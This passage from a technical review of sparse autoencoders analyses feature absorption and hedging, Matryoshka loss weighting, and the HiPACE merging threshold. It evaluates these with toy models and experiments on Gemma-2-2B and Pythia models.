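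(1 + β)(1 − r)h² + βr(1 − h)²

which is lowest at

h = βr / (1 + β − r)

A latent whose decoder contains h of the child does best to fire about h more strongly when the child is present. That is the hedging part of the encoder. The L1 penalty makes it fire more weakly by λ/2 in the earlier example, or λ/(2β) once the inner loss has weight β. That is the absorption part. Together,

child in the parent's encoder ≈ h − λ/(2β)

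A larger β raises the first term and lowers the second, so some value of β makes them equal. In the toy test, r = 0.15 and β = 0.25 give h = 0.034. The two terms then cancel if λ is about 0.017.

At that point, the exact cancellation happens only in the encoder, and the decoder of the parent's latent still contains 0.034 of each child. The formula gives 0.15 with a detached inner level, so balancing removes most of the mixing in the decoder, but only because β is small.

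### Three children that one weight cannot balance

Absorption and hedging are easier to balance when the children fire equally often. Chanin and colleagues repeated the test with children that fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's firings. They adjusted β by hand and found that about 0.17 worked best, but latent 1 still absorbed the rarest child slightly and hedged slightly towards the most common one.

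The estimate reproduces this pattern with the same λ of 0.017:

| Child's rate given the parent | Hedging part at β = 0.17 | Absorption part | Child in the parent's encoder | β that would balance this child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.003 | −0.050 | −0.047 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.035 | −0.050 | −0.015 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.127 | −0.050 | +0.077 | 0.10 |

The child's firing rate determines the balance between hedging and absorption because it affects only the hedging term. Hedging, where the parent latent includes some of the child feature, helps on inputs that contain the child and hurts on inputs that contain the parent without it, so the best amount depends on how common each kind of input is. Absorption, where the parent latent fires more weakly when the child is present, has both its benefit and its harm on inputs that contain the child. If the child fires ten times as often, both grow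 tenfold and the best amount of absorption stays the same.

The inner loss therefore needs a heavier weight for a rare child than for a common one to stop the parent's latent from dipping. These numbers are rough, since λ was chosen to fit the first test and the children are treated one at a time, but no choice of λ would give all three children the same balancing weight. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate coefficient for each latent, but by this arithmetic a parent with several unequal children would need a weight for each pair of inner and outer latents, which the paper also mentions as a possible direction.

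Language models presumably have many such parent features. "Noun" has some common children and thousands of very rare ones, so any fixed weight should leave the rare ones absorbed and the common ones hedged.

### Balancing on Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with k = 40 and 500 million tokens of text. Each SAE had five nested levels, with 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Tuning a separate weight for each level would have required a very large search, so they set the outermost weight to 1 and multiplied by a constant at each step inwards. A multiplier of 0.75, for example, gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each multiplier.

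They scored the SAEs mainly with SAEBench. Besides absorption and feature splitting, three kinds of test matter here:

- *Sparse probing* here uses only the single best latent for each concept. Chanin and colleagues added a set of parts of speech, such as plural nouns and personal pronouns, because such general concepts belong in the innermost level and should suffer most from both faults.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents for one class and checks whether a probe for that class gets worse while probes for other classes do not.
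- *Spurious concept removal* (SCR) starts from a probe trained on data in which two properties, for example profession and gender, always go together. It removes a few latents for the unwanted property and measures how far this corrects the probe.

A multiplier of around 0.75 did better than both the ordinary SAE (multiplier 0) and the standard Matryoshka SAE (multiplier 1) on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, and it still did well on absorption. SCR, however, seemed to improve at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing and say they do not fully understand why the results differ.

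TPP counts damage to every other class, but SCR covers only one other property, so a hedged latent that contains bits of many related features might lose more on TPP. The paper does not test this guess.

The SCR result also appeared in another set of SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features* had tried giving the inner levels less weight, using 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for three levels instead of equal thirds. SCR and absorption both got worse, while the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations improved. The paper concluded that equal weights were better, but it did not consider hedging. The two papers disagree more about which measurements should decide the weights than about the measurements themselves.

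The best multiplier lies between the two extremes, as the theory of cancellation predicts. This is weaker evidence than the toy test because many trade-offs have a best value in the middle. Chanin and colleagues report no hedging degree for these SAEs, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether hedging fell as the multiplier did. The formula above also does not carry over directly, because it assumes an L1 penalty, while BatchTopK limits the number of active latents.

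Another experiment in *Learning Multi-Level Features* comes closer to separating the effects of absorption and hedging. It stopped the outer levels' losses from changing the inner latents, as in the detached toy SAE. On Gemma-2-2B this reduced absorption at low L0, but sparse probing and SCR got worse. Probing would get worse if the inner latents were now free of absorption but hedged more. The worse SCR score counts against explaining the other experiment by saying that hedging does little harm to SCR.

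Results from varying the number of levels support the same conclusion. With ten levels, the smallest of which had only 384 latents, absorption improved slightly, but the language model's predictions and the automated interpretability scores got clearly worse. With three levels, absorption got worse and the predictions improved.

### Offsetting a cause or removing it

Balancing does not remove the causes of absorption and hedging. The outer level still has a lower sparsity penalty when the parent's latent activates less, and the inner level still has a lower reconstruction error when that latent includes part of the child. The weight β only sets the point where these two effects are equal for a child with a particular firing rate, and that point moves if the sparsity penalty or the text changes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does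 not guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* compares its two-L0 remedy to a Matryoshka SAE with several L0 values instead of several widths. But the high-L0 loss has no systematic error in the opposite direction to the low-L0 loss's error, so the two losses do not cancel in the same way.

Snap loss, by contrast, targets the squared error, which causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues used it at every level of the Matryoshka SAE with three parents. The parent latents no longer contained their child features, and the child latents had no negative components of one another. On Gemma-2-2B, however, snap loss made no clear difference to Matryoshka SAEs either.

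## Predicting when merging pays: closed-form conditions of 2026

In a strict hierarchy, merging the parent into the child's latent lowers the sparsity penalty, however small λ is. *HiPACE*, from September 2026, studies the opposite merger, in which an SAE stops representing the children separately and represents only the direction they share. It derives a formula for the λ at which this merger starts to lower the total loss.

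### One latent in place of several

The model starts from a parent direction v of length 1, for example "fruit". Each of K children has its own direction r_i, also of length 1 and perpendicular to v and to the other children's directions. The vector for child i is

u_i = v + α · r_i

where α sets how far a child departs from the parent. Each child fires independently with probability p, and an activation is the sum of the vectors of all children that fire. If k of them fire, the activation contains k · v plus α times each of their own directions.

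The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent. *HiPACE* compares two dictionaries on such an input. The first has one latent per child, along u_i. It reconstructs the input exactly with k active latents, so it costs λk. The second has a single latent along v, which fires at strength k. It leaves out k perpendicular pieces with a squared length of α² each, so it costs α²k + λ. The single latent is cheaper when λ is above

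λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

When k children are active, merging them removes k − 1 active latents and adds k errors of α². With α = 1, two active children give a loss of 2λ if kept separate and 2 + λ if merged, so merging lowers the loss when λ exceeds 2. With four active children, the losses are 4λ and 4 + λ, so the threshold falls to 1.33. If only one child is active, merging adds an error without removing any active latents, so it never lowers the loss.

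These values are high compared with the earlier examples, most of which used a λ of 0.2 or less. The threshold falls into that range when the children are similar. With α = 0.2, it is 0.08 for two active children and about 0.05 for four. The formula therefore predicts merging mainly for children that barely differ.

### The reverse of the earlier meaning

*HiPACE* calls the single latent "absorption" because the children disappear into the parent's direction. Since 2024, other researchers have used the word for the reverse, where the parent disappears into a child's latent.

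"Child coding" in *HiPACE* is close to that older kind of absorption. Each latent along u_i already contains the parent, and with α = 1 it writes parent + child, exactly like the absorbing latent in the four-feature toy model. That model also had a latent for the parent alone, which the dictionary doesn't need here because the parent never fires without a child.

The comparison leaves out the true features, with one latent along v and one along each r_i. Adding them for α = 1 gives:

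| Dictionary | Active latents | Squared error | Cost for k = 2 | Cost for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True features | k + 1 | 0 | 3λ | 5λ |
| Child coding (close to absorption in the 2024 sense) | k | 0 | 2λ | 4λ |
| Parent only (absorption in *HiPACE*) | 1 | k | 2 + λ | 4 + λ |

The loss is always λ higher with the true features than with child coding, so an SAE below the *HiPACE* threshold still absorbs features in the older sense. Above the threshold, a second, coarser merger lowers the loss.

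An appendix to *HiPACE* separates the two meanings of absorption, but it tests for the new one by checking whether the dictionary contains a latent aligned with the parent, and a dictionary of true features would also pass that test. The appendix also attributes absorption in the older sense to "L1 hedging dynamics", which conflates absorption with hedging, although the two have different causes.

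If the innermost latent of a Matryoshka SAE points along v, the only remaining choice is whether to add a latent for each active child's own direction. Each such latent adds λ to the loss and removes an error of α², so the threshold is α² for any k. With α = 1 and two active children, the threshold is 1 instead of 2. A Matryoshka SAE would thus drop children at a lower λ, even though it has fewer holes in its parent latents.

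### Cheaper dictionaries than these two

*HiPACE* also considers mixtures that combine a parent latent with latents for some of the children's own directions. With m active latents, a mixture beats the parent alone only if λ is below α², and beats child coding only if λ is above α²(1 + 1/(k − m)), so no value of λ lets a mixture beat both.

Other dictionaries do better, however. The best single latent for the family is not v but the average of all the child vectors,

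g = v + (α/K) · (r_1 + … + r_K)

A latent along g that fires at strength k reduces the squared error from α²k to α²k(1 − k/K). For a family of four with two active children and α = 1, the error and the threshold both fall from 2 to 1. *HiPACE* proposes this lower threshold as a heuristic for archetypal SAEs, which build their decoder vectors from averages of training samples, but not for ordinary SAEs.

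A wider dictionary can also keep both kinds of latent. The loss penalizes only active latents, so an SAE with latents for v and every u_i can use whichever code gives the lower loss on each input. When exactly one child fires, its own latent always reduces the error. With four children and p = 0.3, this happens on 54% of the inputs where any child fires. The claim that above λ_c the best dictionary "contains only a parent atom" is therefore false if the SAE has enough latents.

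With still more latents, every combination of children could have its own latent. Each input would then add only λ to the loss and leave no error, which is less than under either of the original options when two or more children are active. This would take 15 latents for four children, but 65,535 for 16.

Similarly, under an L1 penalty, merging the children lowers the loss only while the SAE has no spare latents. Dorrell proves that a new latent can lower the loss if any input has a reconstruction error longer than half the L1 coefficient. On an input where a latent fires, shrinkage already leaves an error of exactly that length along the latent's direction. If the latent also omits details of the children, the error is longer, so adding a latent can lower the loss.

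### Tests on artificial data

The formula is most accurate in a test that involves no training. *HiPACE* generated 20,000 inputs for each of 30 combinations of K and α², with p = 0.3. For each combination, it computed the loss of both codes on every input and recorded the λ at which the parent code had the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. With the most common value of k, the formula's largest error across the 30 combinations was 5.3%.

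This confirms that one typical k can replace the whole distribution. But the check compares the same two losses that define the threshold, so it doesn't test whether an SAE would learn either dictionary.

Training TopK SAEs is a better test, although a TopK SAE limits the number of active latents instead of using a penalty λ. The predicted switch came within one active latent of the observed one in 12 of 16 settings. The four misses were all in families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own directions. *HiPACE* attributes the misses to mixed dictionaries. This explanation is plausible, but it means the two-way comparison fails for the largest families tested.

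### Families of words in Pythia-160m

*HiPACE* used families of nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and public TopK SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160m. It scored each family by how closely the SAE's decoder vectors matched the shared direction, minus how closely they matched the individual children on average. Merging is less favorable for families with a higher estimated threshold, so their scores should be lower.

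The study used 50 families to choose how to estimate the shared direction at each layer, then fixed the whole procedure before applying it to new families. It used the family's average at layer 6 and the direction in which the family's members varied most at layer 11. The table shows rank correlations that control for family size.

| Layer | First 50 families | New families | Number of new families | p against random groups |
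|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 | 0.002 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 | 0.002 |

The last column compares the result for new families with 500 random regroupings, in which children from other families replaced the real ones. None produced an equally strong correlation, which gives p = 0.002, the smallest value possible with 500 draws. The family average at layer 11, which was not the chosen measure there, did not stand out from random groups (p = 0.108). These controls make chance and family size unlikely explanations, but they do not jointly match the groups for word frequency, similarity of meaning and decoder vector length.

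The correlations provide less evidence about the formula itself. The study had no count of active children, k, so it used the family size, K, and estimated the threshold as α²K/(K − 1). In the first set, families had 4 to 10 children, so the factor K/(K − 1) varied only from 1.11 to 1.33, and controlling for K removes most of this variation. The correlations therefore mainly show that the SAE represents a family more by its shared direction when the members differ less. The theory predicts this, but so would many other accounts of how an SAE groups similar vectors. Each test word also names only one child, and under the formula, merging is never beneficial when only one child is active.

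*HiPACE* varied k directly by combining stored activations for one to four children and passing them through the SAE. The response along the parent direction rose with the number of children (rank correlation 0.96 at layer 6). The theoretical model defines the parent's strength as k, so this result supports the model's description of the data more than its claim about loss.

In a last experiment, adding the parent direction to the language model's activations at layer 6 raised the median score for the parent word, relative to alternatives, by 0.0523, while adding random directions had almost no effect. But adding a child's direction raised the score by the same amount, so the experiment doesn't show whether a latent represents the parent or one of its children.

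### The preregistered test

*HiPACE* had originally planned and preregistered a different test, at layer 6. For each of the 50 families, the test identified the latent that fired most strongly on each child word, then computed the share of the family's words that had the most common of these latents. A high share would mean that one latent dominated the family. *HiPACE* predicted a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower between this share and the estimated threshold. The correlation was +0.41 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.62), so the prediction was false by the preregistered rule.

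The paper attributes the positive correlation to family size. The most common latent accounts for at least a quarter of the words in a family of four, but the minimum is only a tenth in a family of ten. The estimated threshold also falls as families grow, which pushes the correlation upwards. Subtracting this baseline lowered the correlations to about zero rather than to the predicted negative value. Two other ways of estimating the parent direction gave correlations of +0.10 and +0.46. A replication on another part of the network gave +0.12 for Pythia-160m and +0.49 for the larger Pythia-410m.

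*HiPACE* developed the successful measure after this failure but finalized it before scoring the new families, which guards against tuning it to them. The original prediction still failed. Together, the two results support the weaker claim that the decoder vectors reflect how similar a family's members are. There is no evidence that families with a lower threshold share a single dominant latent.

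### Does a cosine of 0.94 exclude hedging?

Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder vectors alike, so a high cosine similarity between them does not rule out hedging. *HiPACE* nevertheless concludes that hedging doesn't explain its results, based on a median similarity of 0.94 across the 50 latents it checked.

The *HiPACE* model contains a counterexample. The best single latent, g, contains a share α/K of every child, yet its encoder and decoder can both point exactly along g. So the fact that the unexpected +0.43 correlation did not change after controlling for encoder-decoder similarity is not evidence against hedging.

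A similarity of 0.94 also doesn't rule out partial absorption in the older sense, since it fits the path in the 2024 proof at δ = 0.36. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper's hedging score is 1 minus this similarity, so its median should be 0.06, but the paper reports 0.014.

The hedging degree would be a more direct test.

### A condition for leaving a feature out

Dorrell derives a condition for hedging that does use the statistics of the data. It applies to a latent and a feature that the dictionary has left out:

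1. Measure the error that the missing feature leaves on each input, with an average of zero over all inputs.
2. Keep only the inputs on which the latent is inactive, and divide each error by the variance of the errors over all inputs.
3. Multiply the smallest and largest results by half the L1 coefficient.
4. Check that the negative of the cosine similarity between the latent and the missing feature lies between these two numbers.

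If it does not, some small change to the latent's activations lowers the loss.

Dorrell's example is a dictionary with a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador". When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off too, so its range shrinks to a single point. The "dog" latent must then take in some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two features are perpendicular.

We can apply this to the numbers from the one-latent experiments by Chanin and colleagues. Suppose the latent has the least-squares decoder and fires at a constant strength whenever f1 is present.

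| Relation between f1 and f2 | Error left by f2 when f1 is absent | L1 coefficient needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | −0.2 to 0.8 | any above 0 |
| Strict hierarchy | always 0 | none is enough |
| Positive correlation | −0.1 to 0.9 | 0.21 |
| Anti-correlation | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.035 |

This agrees with the first three experiments, although a coefficient of 0.1 was already enough for the positively correlated pair. It disagrees with the fourth, where a stronger penalty did not remove the mixing. The condition is necessary but not sufficient because it covers only one kind of change to the activations. The anti-correlated latent can also improve by firing more weakly when both features are present.

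Dorrell also considers a looser hierarchy, in which "yellow" can fire weakly without "daytime" but reaches full strength only with it. The condition then fails only if the two directions point partly away from each other.

### Merging that does not pay

An SAE can also merge features even when merging raises its loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features that never fire together and an SAE with two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. One latent fires for either feature and always outputs half of both, while the other latent never fires. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, but it would be zero if each had its own latent. This solution is one of their partial minima, where training can stop.

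They prove that such a trap exists for every division of the features among latents that gives at least one latent several features, provided some encoder can produce that division. The result has no threshold, and it applies even when features almost always fire alone, a case in which merging never helps according to the *HiPACE* formula.

### When parent and child both survive

Other results give conditions under which an SAE keeps the features separate. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a closed-form solution in which features generally shrink or vanish, but it also proves that the best SAE recovers every feature if the features are extremely sparse. This result has little bearing on hierarchies, because a child feature always fires with its parent.

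In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) study hierarchies made of families with one parent and two children, where the parent fires with one child at a time. Instead of a sparsity penalty, the SAE has a fixed limit on how many latents may fire, equal to the number of features present. For an SAE with m latents, they rank the families from most to least frequent and add up the frequencies of all those after the first m/3. If a family's frequency exceeds this total by a large enough constant factor, any SAE close enough to the lowest loss has a latent for the parent and one for each child, and each fires almost exactly when its feature is present.

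The proof requires the strengths of parent and child to vary widely, including inputs where the child is stronger. With activations z_p and z_c, the same vector can be written in many ways:

z_p · parent + z_c · child = (z_p + c · z_c) · parent + z_c · (child − c · parent)

Absorption in the 2024 proof corresponds to a negative c, with c = −δ. If δ = 0.78, the parent has strength 1 and the child has strength 1.5, the parent's latent would need an activation of 1 − 0.78 × 1.5 = −0.17, which is impossible. With a positive c, both latents still fire on the right inputs, but the child's latent subtracts some of the parent. The theorem therefore guarantees when the latents fire but doesn't guarantee which directions they write.

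The constant factor is unknown, so nobody can use the condition to calculate the width a particular SAE needs. Peng and colleagues tested the general prediction on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and measured how well single latents detected word prefixes, places and biological species. At every level of these hierarchies, average detection was best at one of the two largest widths.

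This seems to conflict with the Gemma Scope results, where wider SAEs absorbed more. But Peng and colleagues also raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. For words starting with "a", detection of the parent first got worse with width and then recovered. When the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. The BatchTopK toy model predicts this, since absorption lowers the loss in that model only when the SAE has too few active latents.
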